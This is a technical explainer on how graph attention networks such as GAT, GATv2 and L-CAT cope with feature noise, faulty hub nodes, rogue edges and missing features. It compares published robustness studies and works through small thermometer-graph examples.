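### Computing the scores from averaged features

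A hybrid network chooses between averaging and attention layer by layer, whereas *Learnable Graph Convolutional Attention Networks* (Javaloy, Sánchez-Martín and colleagues, 2022) combines the two inside one layer. Its convolutional attention layer, CAT, first averages each node's feature with those of its neighbours and computes the attention scores from these averages, so noise in a single feature has much less effect on the attention weights. It then applies these weights to the original messages.

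They analysed a version of the block model with three groups of nodes in a row, where the task is to separate the middle group from the outer two. Averaging before scoring reduces the distance needed between the groups by a factor of about

$$|p-q|\,\sqrt{\frac{n}{p+2q}}.$$

The synthetic graphs had 10,000 nodes and $p = 0.5$. The factor is 48 when $q = 0.1$ and 19 when $q = 0.3$. At $q = 0.49$, a node has nearly as many edges to each of the other groups as to its own, so the factor falls to 0.8 and averaging first makes the task slightly harder. The experiments showed the same trade-off. When the groups were close together, GAT could not separate them at any $q$, while CAT separated them perfectly when $q$ was small. When the groups were far apart, GAT separated them perfectly at every $q$, but CAT lost accuracy as $q$ rose.

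Since the best choice depends on the data, Javaloy and colleagues also built L-CAT, which learns how much of each operation to use. Its attention score is

$$s_{ij} = \lambda_1\, a\big(W\tilde{x}_i,\, W\tilde{x}_j\big), \qquad \tilde{x}_i = \frac{x_i + \lambda_2 \sum_{k} x_k}{1 + \lambda_2 m_i},$$

where $a$ is the score function of GAT or GATv2, and the sum runs over node $i$'s $m_i$ neighbours, without the node itself. Training sets $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ between 0 and 1 for each layer. If $\lambda_1$ is 0, all scores are equal and the layer takes a plain average. If $\lambda_1$ is 1, the layer is ordinary attention when $\lambda_2$ is 0 and CAT when $\lambda_2$ is 1.

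The researchers then tested feature noise and structure noise separately on ogbn-arxiv. In one experiment they added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of up to 1 to the node features, and in the other they added false edges with a probability of up to 0.5. On clean data, a GCN and GAT had the same average accuracy, 71.58%. Feature noise hurt the attention models more than the GCN, while false edges hurt the GCN more. CAT withstood feature noise better than ordinary attention, and L-CAT was the most robust model in both experiments.

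These results conflict with the later finding that GATv2 matched a GCN on the same network. The two teams made the features noisy in different ways, one by adding random errors and the other by moving the class means together. They also used different training setups, and either difference could explain the conflict.

The best order of layers is also uncertain. Ma and colleagues recommend averaging first and attending later, but the GATv2 version of L-CAT learned nearly the reverse on clean ogbn-arxiv data. In all five training runs, its first layer ended up as CAT, its second as close to a plain average, and its third as a plain average. Both designs still compute attention scores from features that the network has already averaged. In their 2026 paper on gating and temperature, Ma and colleagues instead soften the attention weights directly with a learned temperature.

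### Two comparisons from 2025

When Lapenna and De Bacco shuffled node features and predicted missing edges, they also tested H2GCN, a network designed for graphs where neighbouring nodes tend to differ, and three probabilistic models that infer groups of nodes from the pattern of edges. H2GCN and GAT were the most sensitive overall.

H2GCN does not use attention, so attention cannot be the only reason for high sensitivity. H2GCN handles each node's own feature separately from its neighbours' features, which may make it depend more on the node's own feature. The probabilistic models withstood the shuffling better, but two of the three use no node features, so shuffling could not affect them. The study did not test a plain GCN classifier.

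Goel and colleagues measured how well six models recovered communities, or groups of densely connected nodes, in synthetic graphs of 1,000 nodes. Each node had 25 neighbours on average and a feature vector of 32 numbers. They added noise to every node's features, either shifting the noise's mean away from zero or increasing its spread, and scored the recovered communities from 0 to 1. GAT's score fell by an average of 78% when the mean shifted and 42.5% when the spread grew.

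The GCN did no better, so the 78% loss does not show that attention is unusually fragile. Under shifted means, the study reports an average loss of 13.8% for the GCN and 10.5% for GAT at each step of increasing noise. Averaging cannot remove an error that has the same mean at every node, so the GCN had no advantage here. When only the spread grew, errors could cancel, and the GCN lost 3.4% per step compared with 5.3% for GAT. The block-model theory predicts this ranking for independent noise on every node.

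Even that advantage disappeared on real data. Across Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed, the greater spread lowered the GCN's score by 14.1% and GAT's by 13.5%. On Cora, shifted means lowered their scores by 74% and 76%, respectively.

| Study and data | Disturbance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, random graphs with 3,000 nodes | Feature noise 0.18 on all nodes; structure noise 5, 9 or 41 | Accuracy rose with attention intensity |
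| Ma and colleagues, random graphs with 3,000 nodes | Feature noise 1, 2 or 5 on all nodes; structure noise 2 | Accuracy fell with attention intensity |
| Ma and colleagues, Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed | Gaussian feature noise on all nodes | GAT ahead of GCN at low noise, behind at high noise |
| Ma and colleagues, ogbn-arxiv | Class means moved closer together; edges altered at random | GATv2 about level with GCN under strong feature noise, ahead under strong structure noise |
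| Javaloy and colleagues, ogbn-arxiv | Gaussian feature noise on all nodes, standard deviation 0 to 1; separately, false edges with probability 0 to 0.5 | GAT and GCN both 71.58% on clean data; feature noise hurt attention more, false edges hurt GCN more; L-CAT most robust to both |
| Lapenna and De Bacco, seven real networks | Features shuffled at 0, 50 or 100% of nodes | GAT and H2GCN the most sensitive at predicting edges |
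| Goel and colleagues, synthetic graphs with 1,000 nodes | Noise on all nodes with shifted mean or greater spread | GAT lost 78% and 42.5% of its score; loss per step 10.5% and 5.3%, against 13.8% and 3.4% for GCN |

### What changes when only a few nodes are bad

All of these studies disturbed every node's features, except in one condition where half of the nodes had shuffled features. None tested the case where only a few nodes are faulty and most receivers have good features of their own. The block model can show how the comparison changes in that case.

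Suppose each node has 192 neighbours from its own class and 64 from the other, as in the noisy experiment on random graphs. Some nodes' features have random errors with a standard deviation of $5\mu$ or $50\mu$, and the rest are exact. The table gives the expected accuracy over all nodes after one layer, for a plain average and for sign-based attention with $t = 1$.

| Share of nodes with errors | Errors of 5μ, plain average | Errors of 5μ, attention | Errors of 50μ, plain average | Errors of 50μ, attention |
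|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 94.5% | 58% | 56% | 51% |
| 50% | 99% | 79% | 59% | 75% |
| 10% | 100% | 96% | 69% | 95% |
| 1% | 100% | 99.6% | 94.5% | 99.5% |

Errors of $5\mu$ at every node and errors of $50\mu$ at 1% of nodes have the same average variance. The plain average reaches 94.5% accuracy in both cases, but attention reaches 58% when every node is noisy and 99.5% when only 1% are. At this intensity, attention nearly always gives a node the class that its own feature indicates. That feature is unreliable when every node is noisy, but it is exact for 99% of nodes in the second case, where attention also keeps the few bad neighbours from changing the result.

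The size of the errors matters as much as the number of faulty nodes. With errors of $5\mu$, the plain average is at least as good as attention at every share of faulty nodes, because averaging over 256 neighbours makes the errors small and also corrects the faulty nodes themselves. A sparse network can tolerate much less error. If a node has four same-class neighbours, as a paper in Cora might, three exact ones add up to $3\mu$, and a fourth with a value of $-4\mu$ is enough to make the average negative.

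When half of the nodes have errors, attention reaches only 79% or 75% in the example, because half of the receivers are comparing an unreliable feature with their neighbours' features. The result for half-shuffled networks therefore does not show how GAT would perform with 1% of nodes faulty.

Protecting healthy nodes also has a cost for the faulty ones. A healthy receiver divides the relative weight of a neighbour with the wrong sign by $e^{2t}$. A faulty receiver whose own sign is wrong reduces the weight of its good neighbours by the same factor. Its exact same-class neighbours can still outweigh the cross-class ones only if

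$$p e^{-t} > q e^{t}, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad e^{2t} < \frac{p}{q}.$$

In the example, $p/q$ is 3, so a layer that must also correct its faulty nodes can reduce a bad neighbour's weight by a factor of at most 3. At $t = 1$ the factor is 7.4, which protects healthy nodes better but misclassifies about half of the nodes with errors of $50\mu$. A plain average can correct a faulty node, but it doesn't reduce the weight of a healthy node's bad neighbours.

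The calculation also assumes that a harmful fault lowers the neighbour's score. This always happens under the sign rule, because a fault that pushes a healthy node towards the wrong class has the wrong sign, but it may not happen with a trained score. In the 2021 study of influence maximisation, a deliberately harmful change to a random 1% of Cora's papers lowered GAT's accuracy about twice as much as the GCN's, so learned attention can be vulnerable even when most receivers are healthy.

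## Why can a faulty, well-connected node defeat attention?

Attention limits the damage from a faulty node only if the fault lowers that node's attention score. In GAT, a large fault in a random direction is as likely to raise the score as to lower it. When it raises the score far enough, the faulty node's message dominates at each of its neighbours, so a faulty hub affects many nodes.

### One sign for all neighbours

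GAT's learned vector $u$ has two halves: $u_1$ multiplies the receiver's transformed feature, and $u_2$ multiplies the sender's. Suppose node $f$ is faulty and its feature changes from $x_f$ to $x_f + r v$, where $v$ is the direction of the error and $r$ is its size. At a healthy neighbour $i$, the score of $f$ becomes

$$s_{if} = \mathrm{LeakyReLU}\big(u_1^{\top} W x_i + u_2^{\top} W x_f + r g\big), \qquad g = u_2^{\top} W v.$$

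Only the term $rg$ grows with the error, and the scores of $i$'s other messages don't change. If $g$ is positive, the score of $f$ rises without limit and its attention weight tends to one. If $g$ is negative, the score falls without limit and the weight tends to zero, although LeakyReLU makes the score fall only a fifth as fast once the sum is below zero.

Because $g$ does not depend on the receiver's feature $x_i$, a large enough error makes the faulty node dominate attention within one head at either all of its neighbours or none of them. This follows from the shared ranking that Brody and colleagues proved for GAT. In their matching task with ten senders, all ten receivers gave the most weight to the same sender, even though every feature was correct.

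Reversing $v$ reverses the sign of $g$, so if the model's weights are already fixed and an error is equally likely to point along $v$ or $-v$, the probability of capture is one half. This probability is derived for one head in one layer, with errors that can grow without limit, and is not a measured failure rate.

The six-node thermometer graph shows both outcomes. The hub is again stuck at 70°C, $W = 1$, and $\phi$ is the identity function. In the score, the receiver's reading has a coefficient of 0.5 per degree, and the sender's has either +0.1 or −0.1. The table gives the temperatures after one layer.

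| Node | Plain average | Attention, sender coefficient +0.1 | Attention, sender coefficient −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *h* | 30.2 | 68.7 | 20.1 |
| *a* | 44.0 | 69.7 | 18.3 |
| *b* | 46.0 | 69.6 | 22.4 |
| *c* | 45.0 | 69.7 | 20.3 |
| *d* | 36.7 | 69.3 | 20.1 |
| *e* | 20.0 | 20.1 | 19.9 |

Every neighbour of the hub ends up within a degree of the false reading with the positive coefficient, and at an ordinary temperature with the negative one.

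Even with a protective sign, a moderate error does some harm because the message grows before its weight falls much. With the coefficient of −0.1, the most harmful error for node *c* is about 13 degrees, which shifts the node's output by 2.8 degrees. With a plain average, the same error would shift it by about 6.4 degrees.

### What the hub's connections add

A faulty node with more neighbours can affect more nodes, though it is no more likely to capture the attention of any one of them. In Kipf and Welling's GCN, a sender's weight shrinks as its degree grows, which limits the damage. GAT lacks this protection because its softmax compares only the scores at one receiver, so the sender's degree has no direct effect.

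If a hub has 100 neighbours and each combines five messages, the hub's message in one layer has a weight of about 0.04 at each neighbour in a GCN with Kipf and Welling's weights, 0.2 under plain averaging, and almost 1 after capture. The hub's total influence, summed over all receivers including itself, is 4.5, 20 and nearly 101 respectively.

Healthy neighbours also protect a receiver less under attention than under averaging. If a node combines one faulty message with 99 healthy ones, a plain average gives the faulty message 1% of the weight. Attention gives it 60% if its score is 5 higher than each of the others. A faulty message gets more than half of the weight when its score exceeds those of $k$ equally scored healthy messages by more than $\ln k$, which is 1.4 for four healthy messages and only 4.6 for 99.

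Averaging the damage over many random faults can hide this behaviour. A faulty hub that has no effect on its neighbours in half the trials and overwhelms them all in the other half can do the same average damage as one that always does moderate harm. A test of random faults should therefore report the distribution of the damage as well as its average.

### Several heads and limited errors

Using several heads doesn't remove the problem. Brody and colleagues' theorem applies to each head separately, so each has its own $g$. If the signs were independent, an error would have a $1/2^8$ (0.4%) chance of escaping capture in every head of an eight-head layer. Heads trained on the same data may well have related signs, which would change this figure.

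A captured head affects only its own part of the layer's output, so the next layer still receives some uncontaminated values. But the next layer also computes new attention scores from the whole output, and those scores can favour or suppress the contaminated node. The one-layer derivation does not show which will happen.

A faulty node can capture attention only if its error is also large relative to the trained attention parameters. A single word feature in Cora or CiteSeer cannot take an extreme value, although many altered words can push the attention score in the same direction. Sensor readings have a wider range, but instruments saturate and software may clip their values.

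If a sensor always sends the same features $x^*$ when it fails, an operator can check the risk without simulating the whole graph. The failed sensor contributes $u_2^\top W x^*$ to every first-layer score. The operator can compare this number with $u_2^\top W x_j$ for healthy sensors to see whether the failed sensor will rank near the top or the bottom.

### When the faulty node is the receiver

A faulty node also receives messages, and its false feature affects how it weighs its neighbours. GAT scores each neighbour by adding a term from the receiver to a term from the neighbour, then applying LeakyReLU. The receiver's term is the same in every score at that node, so a false feature there cannot change the order of the neighbours' weights. It can still make those weights more or less even by moving the sums across LeakyReLU's bend at zero.

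The score for the node's own message contains the false feature twice, once as the receiver and once as the sender, so it has a sender term $rg$ that the other scores lack. As the error grows, the weight of this message therefore tends to one if $g$ is positive and to zero if $g$ is negative.

The sign of $g$ thus affects the faulty node and its healthy neighbours alike. When $g$ is negative, the neighbours ignore the faulty node, and it takes its new value from them. In the thermometer example, the hub recovers to 20.1°C. When $g$ is positive, the neighbours take on the error and the hub stays at 68.7°C.

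Mustafa and Burkholz treat a related coupling between the two directions of an edge as an obstacle, because in their task the two nodes should ignore each other. The coupling is useful when one node is faulty, because the healthy node should ignore the faulty one, while the faulty node should rely on the healthy one.

GATv2 loosens this coupling. It applies a LeakyReLU to each unit of $W_1x_i + W_2x_j$, where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the parts of its matrix that act on the receiver and the sender. A large error in $x_i$ determines which units are positive and which are negative. Positive units pass on the differences between neighbours at full strength, and negative units pass them on at one fifth of it. Because the units can rank neighbours differently, changing their relative strength can change the overall ranking.

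The hub's neighbours *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* read 18, 22, 20 and 21°C. Under the distance score from the earlier section, which GATv2 can represent, their ranking depends on the hub's reading as follows.

| Hub's reading | Ranking of its neighbours, highest score first |
|---|---|
| 20°C, correct | *c*, *d*, then *a* and *b* tied |
| 70°C | *b*, *d*, *c*, *a* |
| −30°C | *a*, *c*, *d*, *b* |

The reordering does little damage here because all four neighbours have sensible readings. It would matter more if some neighbours belonged to another class. The larger problem, as in the five-message example, is that the faulty node gives too much weight to its own message. If the score falls by 0.1 per degree of difference between readings, a hub stuck at 70°C gives itself 97% of the weight, and its updated value is about 68.6°C.

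The three cases differ in whom they protect from a large error:

| Attention score | Healthy neighbours | Faulty node |
|---|---|---|
| GAT, positive $g$ | Take on the error | Keeps its error |
| GAT, negative $g$ | Ignore the faulty node | Recovers from its neighbours |
| GATv2 with the distance score | Ignore the faulty node | Keeps its error |

A faulty sender can also capture attention in GATv2. When the error in a sender's feature is very large, the receiver's contribution becomes negligible, and the score grows in proportion to $u^\top\mathrm{LeakyReLU}(W_2v)$, which is again the same for every receiver. Unlike in GAT, this number can be negative for both $v$ and $-v$, so GATv2 can suppress large errors in both directions if it learned to do so in training.

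### Attention that behaves like averaging

A well-connected node can also keep its influence because attention gives all neighbours nearly the same weight. Shanthamallu, Thiagarajan and Spanias (2018), in *Improving Robustness of Attention Models on Graphs*, found this in GATs trained on Cora and CiteSeer. A node receiving five messages gave each a weight of about 0.2, and the weights were almost equal even at a node receiving 75. Nodes with many neighbours therefore had the most influence overall, because they contributed to more averages.

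Their attention score, as printed, has no LeakyReLU. The receiver's term therefore cancels completely in the softmax, and the ratio of a faulty sender's weight to a healthy sender's is the same at every receiver. This also removes the sharpening and flattening described above.

Attention in the original GAT is also nearly uniform. In *A Statistical Characterization of Attentions in Graph Neural Networks*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2019) trained its released code 100 times on each of the three citation networks. On Cora, the difference between the largest and smallest weight at a node averaged 0.006 in the first layer and 0.007 in the second. A node's weight on its own message averaged 0.275.

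The pattern of attention weights depends on the data. On PPI, a set of graphs in which nodes are proteins and edges are interactions between them, different attention heads favoured different neighbours. The weights became more concentrated in deeper layers, but not because nodes mainly attended to themselves. Training on more of the nodes concentrated the weights further. Li and colleagues could identify which dataset a graph came from with 97.4% accuracy, using only summary statistics of its attention weights.

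A reply on GitHub gives a plausible explanation for the citation networks. Their edges mostly join papers of the same class, so something close to a plain average already gets most of the possible accuracy.

Near-uniform attention does not exclude a faulty node, but it does make it harder for that node to take most of the weight. The average weights on Cora suggest that scores within a neighbourhood differ by roughly 0.02. To outweigh four healthy messages combined, a faulty node's score would have to exceed theirs by 1.4, about 60 times that difference. This is a rough estimate from averages, but it suggests that an ordinary fault in a Cora paper would have much the same effect as under plain averaging. More selective attention, as on PPI, can reduce a bad neighbour's weight further, but it can also increase it further.

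### Rogue nodes with false edges

Shanthamallu and colleagues tested the effect of "rogue" nodes, which they made by choosing papers at random from the validation set, deleting their citations, and linking each one to many randomly chosen papers. These nodes kept their correct words, so the experiment measures structure noise rather than feature noise, but it still shows how much influence a misleading hub can have.

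The table gives accuracy on Cora, averaged over 20 random versions of each altered graph. "Robust GAT" is a variant with two extra penalties in its training loss.

| Rogue nodes | False edges per rogue node | GAT (%) | Robust GAT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 81.4 | 82.4 |
| 50 | 200 | 79.7 | 80.0 |
| 50 | 500 | 67.4 | 69.2 |
| 60 | 500 | 58.2 | 62.1 |
| 70 | 500 | 33.6 | 44.8 |
| 100 | 500 | 15.4 | 20.6 |

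On CiteSeer with 50 rogue nodes, GAT's accuracy fell from 68.1% to 36.6% when the number of edges per rogue node rose from 50 to 500. Robust GAT's accuracy fell from 69.9% to 39.4%.

The most damaging settings change the graph far more than a few faults would. Fifty rogue nodes with 500 edges each add about 25,000 false edges to Cora's 5,278 real ones. An average paper then has about nine false edges and four real ones. GAT tolerated 2,500 false edges fairly well, even though that is almost half the number of real edges.

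The experiment also does not show that attention is worse than graph convolution, because it includes no GCN. Kipf and Welling's weights would give each rogue node, with its 500 false edges, only about a sixth of the weight of an ordinary neighbour with an average number of links. That might have protected a GCN considerably.

The 100 rogue nodes also make up a fifth of the standard split's 500 validation papers. If validation accuracy determined when training stopped, as is usual with GAT, some of the drop in accuracy could come from stopping at a bad point.

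### Two penalties that are constant as printed

Robust GAT is meant to encourage uniform weights while limiting the influence of any one node. In the notation used here, its two penalties for a graph with $n$ nodes and $K$ heads are

$$L_{\mathrm{unif}} = \frac{1}{nK}\sum_{k,i}\big(\|\alpha_i^k\|_0 - d_i\big), \qquad L_{\mathrm{excl}} = \frac{1}{nK}\sum_{k,j,i}|\alpha_{ij}^k|.$$

$\|\alpha_i^k\|_0$ is the number of nonzero attention weights at receiver $i$ in head $k$. Softmax weights are always positive, so this equals the number of messages, which does not change during training, and the first penalty is therefore constant. Its sign also conflicts with the stated aim, because ignoring a neighbour completely would lower the penalty.

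The second penalty adds up all the attention weights. In each head, the weights at each receiver sum to one, so over $n$ receivers and $K$ heads they sum to $nK$, and the penalty always equals 1. The penalty is therefore the same whether one hub dominates or all nodes have equal influence. Squaring each sender's total before summing would distinguish the two cases, but the printed formula does not include this square.

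Both terms are constants, so they have no gradient and can't change how gradient descent trains the model. Yet Robust GAT did better than GAT in all 27 distinct settings the paper reports, by as much as 11.5 points. Such a consistent difference is unlikely to be due to chance alone, so the training procedure probably differed from the formulas.

Dropout, which randomly sets numbers to zero during training, would not normally make either penalty reduce the influence of hubs. The implementation in *Graph Attention Networks (GAT)* applies dropout after the softmax, so some of the weights used in training are zero and their sum varies. If the penalties used those weights, the second one would no longer be constant. But dropout normally scales up the remaining weights to keep their expected sum at one, so the second penalty would add random noise to the gradients without, on average, training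 the model to make hubs less influential. The count in the first penalty would still have no useful gradient.

Later accounts do not settle whether these two penalties limit a hub's influence, so the reported improvement is not evidence that they do. Shanthamallu, Thiagarajan and Spanias (2020) presented the analysis at a conference in *A Regularized Attention Mechanism For Graph Attention Networks*. Shanthamallu's (2021) dissertation, *Representation Learning for Graph Structured Data using Deep Neural Networks*, lists the robust variant among its contributions and describes the threat as structural noise, but does not give the method its own chapter.

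### GAT when one node has a harmful feature

The single-node study by Finkelshtein and colleagues is a closer test of false features. After training, they altered one paper's features for each target. GAT and the GCN started from different accuracies, so the table compares how many points of accuracy each lost.

| Altered node | Cora, GAT | Cora, GCN | CiteSeer, GAT | CiteSeer, GCN | PubMed, GAT | PubMed, GCN |
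|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random node within reach | 10.3 | 9.0 | 20.2 | 20.8 | 6.1 | 4.2 |
| Random node, no direct neighbours | 5.8 | 4.0 | 10.9 | 7.3 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Direct neighbour with the fewest neighbours | 18.8 | 19.3 | 29.0 | 34.0 | 23.5 | 12.5 |
| The target itself | 22.8 | 27.1 | 34.5 | 45.1 | 27.3 | 32.2 |

Altering the target's least-connected neighbour reduced GAT's accuracy on PubMed from 75.0% to 51.5%, nearly twice the GCN's loss. On Cora the two models lost about the same, and on CiteSeer GAT lost less. The 11-point difference between the models' losses on PubMed is larger than the variation in GAT's accuracy on the altered data between training runs, which was about 5.5 points.

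Differences in the features may explain part of this pattern. In Cora and CiteSeer, the search could only switch words on or off, whereas PubMed's word frequencies can take larger values. When the researchers raised the cap on the change to each PubMed entry, GAT's accuracy fell much more steeply than that of the GCN and two other models without attention. The highest cap they tested, 0.3, is more than seven times the average nonzero entry.

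Capture would produce a steep fall, because a larger error increases both the message and its weight. The one-half probability does not limit the damage in this test, since the search can choose a direction that raises the score. But the study did not record attention weights, and GraphSAGE, which has no attention, lost even more accuracy on PubMed when the altered node was the neighbour with the fewest neighbours, falling from 75.9% to 43.6%. Capture therefore cannot be the only explanation for large losses.

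GAT was also easier than the GCN to steer towards a particular wrong class when the altered node was random. The search succeeded for 13.7% of targets on Cora, 28.7% on CiteSeer and 15.5% on PubMed, compared with 9.1%, 21.6% and 12.7% for the GCN. This may be because some receivers were largely copying the faulty message. However, when the search altered the neighbour with the fewest connections, it steered GAT less often than the GCN on CiteSeer, at 18.4% against 30.9%.

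Altering the target itself hurt GAT less than the GCN on all three networks. One possible reason is that a GAT receiver can sometimes give its own bad message less weight, although a search for the worst change should avoid errors that GAT would discount this way. Another is that the search worked less well on GAT.

The faulty nodes in these tests were not chosen for being hubs. The tests show that one faulty node can seriously damage a GAT prediction, but so far only the derivation supports the claim that a hub can damage the predictions for all its neighbours at once.

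### Outlying nodes in more recent work

Goel and colleagues suggest that GAT did badly under shifted features in their 2025 tests because the shift disrupted its learned attention patterns. The GAT formula only partly supports this. If every node's features shift by the same vector, every sum inside LeakyReLU shifts by the same amount, so the first layer still ranks neighbours in the same order. The shift can change how much the attention weights differ, but it also changes all the messages, which would harm a model without attention too.

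A fault at one node changes that node's attention score relative to the others. Work on anomaly detection has begun to address this problem. *Cross-Domain Graph Anomaly Detection via Test-Time Training with Homophily-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) takes the smaller of the two attention weights along an edge and uses it in both directions. This is meant to keep anomalous nodes from distorting the representations of normal ones.

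This rule would block the form of capture derived above if it were applied to GAT's softmax weights. A faulty hub with positive $g$ gets nearly all the weight at its neighbours, but it also gives nearly all its own weight to itself, which leaves almost none for them. The rule would use this near-zero weight. It would also limit healthy hubs. A hub that divides its attention equally among 100 neighbours and itself gives each a weight of about 0.01, so each neighbour would give the hub's message only about 0.01 in return.

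An earlier method in *Learning on Graphs with Out-of-Distribution Nodes* (2023) is also meant to block messages between normal nodes and outliers, because ordinary attention weights may not distinguish the two. Blocking both directions protects the healthy nodes but prevents a faulty node from using their messages to recover. GAT with negative $g$ avoids this problem because its weights can differ by direction, suppressing the faulty hub's messages to its neighbours while keeping their messages to the hub.

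## What happens when features are missing rather than wrong?

Missing features are easier to handle than wrong ones because an operator usually knows which features are missing. Most of the harm comes from the values the software fills in for the missing ones.

A node may be missing a single entry, as when an air-quality station reports everything except ozone, or it may be missing all of its features while its edges remain. If the software fills a gap with a zero, the model can treat the zero as a real value. For a thermometer, that would be a reading of 0°C, and in the Cora citation dataset it would mean that a paper doesn't contain a particular word.

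### What a zero does in each layer

Suppose thermometer *c* in the six-node graph stops reporting and the software enters 0. The plain average of the hub's five readings (20, 18, 22, 0 and 21) is then 16.2, compared with 20.2 when *c* works. The zero adds nothing to the sum, but the layer still divides by five. In general, if $m$ of a node's $d$ messages are zero, the layer multiplies the average of the others by $(d-m)/d$.

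Masking a node means leaving out its message. In a GCN, this alone changes nothing because the message was already zero. The layer must also rescale the remaining weights, here by dividing by four instead of five, which gives 20.25.

In GAT, a zero feature removes the sender's term from the attention score:

$$s_{ic} = \mathrm{LeakyReLU}\big(u_1^{\top} W x_i\big).$$

This score depends only on the receiver, and the softmax turns it into a positive weight, so the silent node still affects the layer's output. Its weight is larger than that of any healthy neighbour whose sender term is negative. The table shows the hub's value after one layer, with the same attention scores as in the stuck-hub example.

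| Layer | *c* reads 20 | *c* filled with 0 | Weight of the zero | *c* masked, weights rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 20.2 | 16.2 | 0.20 | 20.3 |
| Attention, sender coefficient +0.1 | 20.4 | 19.8 | 0.03 | 20.5 |
| Attention, sender coefficient −0.1 | 20.0 | 7.0 | 0.65 | 20.0 |

The coefficient of −0.1 gives high readings a low score, which protected the hub's neighbours when the hub was stuck at 70°C. It therefore also gives a zero a high score, and the hub drops to 7°C. Masking fixes this if the layer removes *c* before the softmax, which then divides all the weight among the other four. Removing *c* after the softmax would leave the hub at 7°C.

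In *RIDA*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) keep filled-in values out of their attention mechanism and rescale real values to between 0.1 and 1, so that only a missing value is 0. This distinction lasts only until the first averaging step, because an average of zeros and real values can also fall between 0.1 and 1. They add that self-loops can enlarge the effect of missing values. In the example, *c* averages its own zero with the hub's 20 and ends at 10, but without a self-loop it would end at 20. Their own update still keeps part of each node's previous value, which works like a weaker self-loop.

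Some software marks a missing value as NaN ("not a number"), and any arithmetic on a NaN gives NaN. One missing entry then turns the node's whole message into NaN, along with the output of every neighbour that uses the message. Even a weight of zero doesn't remove it, because zero times NaN is NaN. In an attention layer the score also becomes NaN, which makes all the attention weights at that receiver NaN. A NaN at *a* spoils five of the six thermometers' outputs after two layers. If the software stores the graph as a full table, with zeros for absent edges, a single layer spoils all six. During training, one NaN in the loss can ruin every trained weight at the next update. Unlike a false zero, this failure is easy to notice.

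### Filling the gap

The simplest methods replace a missing value with zero, or with the mean or median of that feature over the nodes that have it. If the software has already shifted each feature to have a mean of zero, zero filling and mean filling are the same. In word data, the median is almost always zero, so median filling matches zero filling. None of these methods uses the graph, so in a network of thermometers, every missing reading would get the same value regardless of the thermometer's location.

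Feature propagation, which Rossi, Kenlay and colleagues (2021) proposed in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Feature Propagation in Learning on Graphs*, fills gaps from neighbouring nodes before the graph neural network sees the data. It chooses the missing values that minimise the Dirichlet energy, which adds up the squared differences between the values at the two ends of each edge. At the minimum, every missing value equals a weighted average of its neighbours' values. The method gets there by repeating one update:

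$$x_i^{(t+1)} = \begin{cases} x_i & \text{if the value is known,}\\[2pt] \sum_{j} a_{ij}\, x_j^{(t)} & \text{if it is missing.}\end{cases}$$

The sum includes node $i$'s neighbours but not node $i$ itself, and the weights $a_{ij}$ depend only on the graph. In a plain average, each weight is one divided by the number of neighbours.

Suppose thermometers *d* and *e* are both missing their readings and start at 0. At each step, *d* averages the hub's 20 with *e*'s current value, and *e* copies *d*'s current value. Over the first four steps *d* goes to 10, 10, 15 and 15, with *e* one step behind. Both approach 20, while their true readings were 21 and 19. The known values never change, so the starting zeros don't affect the final result.

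Rossi and colleagues found that with feature propagation, accuracy fell by only about 4% in relative terms when 99% of the features were missing, averaged over seven benchmarks. Ferrini and colleagues later got less favourable results using F1, a score that balances missed cases against false ones, where 1 is perfect. With 99% of entries missing at random, feature propagation lost 10% of its F1 on PubMed and 14% on CiteSeer. On Cora its F1 fell from 0.88 to 0.07, about what a model scores by putting every paper in the largest class. Filling the missing entries with zeros still scored 0.66 on Cora, so useful information remained and the feature propagation model had probably failed to train.

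Feature propagation treats values filled from a measured neighbour the same as values filled from several edges away. PCFI, a later method, gives each filled value a confidence based on its distance from the nearest node where that feature is known. In the example, *d* would count for more than *e*. PCFI also passes information between different features.

GCNmf represents missing features with a mixture of several Gaussian distributions, rather than a single guess, and computes the first layer's expected output over that mixture. For example, if a missing value is equally likely to be −1 or +1, filling in the mean gives 0, and ReLU then outputs 0. But ReLU turns −1 into 0 and leaves +1 at 1, so the expected output is 0.5.

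Attention can also do the filling. A method called FairAC uses it to combine information from the neighbours of a node with missing features.

### Giving the model a list of the gaps

Ferrini and colleagues propose a simpler method, GNNmim. It fills each missing entry with zero and adds a mask to the node's features, with a 1 for every missing entry and a 0 for every known one. The model is otherwise a standard graph neural network. *Why GNNs Look Robust to Missing Features*, a plain-language summary of the study, explains that the zeros are placeholders and that the model uses the mask to know when to disregard them.

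If $\tilde{x}_j$ is the zero-filled feature and $m_j$ the mask, the first message becomes

$$W_x \tilde{x}_j + W_m m_j,$$

where $W_x$ and $W_m$ are the parts of the trained matrix that act on each. Training can therefore choose its own filler. With $W_x = 1$ and $W_m = 20$, a silent thermometer sends a message of 20, so mean filling is one of the options available to the model. The mask also reaches the neighbours. The hub in the example would learn that its average is 16.2 and that a fifth of its messages are missing, which is enough to recover $16.2/0.8 = 20.25$.

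In a GAT, the mask would also enter the attention score, so the score would no longer depend on the receiver alone. Training could then lower the scores of nodes with missing features. Ferrini and colleagues list the best-performing layer type for each dataset and pattern of missing values, but graph attention never appears in that list, so their results do not show whether a GAT would learn to do this.

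### Missing by chance and missing for a reason

Filling gaps with likely values is justified if the pattern of gaps carries no information of its own. Statisticians call data "missing completely at random" when the chance of a gap is unrelated to the data, and "missing at random" when that chance depends only on known values. Ferrini and colleagues also require that the gaps give no further information about the class once the features are known. They prove that the model can ignore the pattern of gaps and work with the likely values under these conditions.

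Data are "missing not at random" when the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself. For example, if a thermometer shuts down above 40°C, a missing reading is evidence of heat. Filling the gap with an average of 20°C hides that evidence, but the mask preserves it by marking the reading as missing.

Ferrini and colleagues tested five patterns:

- every entry has the same chance of being missing;
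- whole nodes, chosen at random, are silent;
- the features most informative about the class are missing most often;
- high values are missing most often;
- values that help to identify a node's class are missing most often.

The first three count as missing completely at random, and the last two as missing not at random.

### Why Cora is a poor test

Most earlier studies deleted feature entries from Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed, where most methods score well until about 90% of the entries are gone. With 90% of entries missing at random from Cora, feature propagation still has an F1 of 0.86, compared with 0.88 on complete data. Exceptions include GCNmf, which falls to 0.48 under the same conditions, and zero filling, which drops from 0.86 to 0.76 when 80% of the papers have no features.

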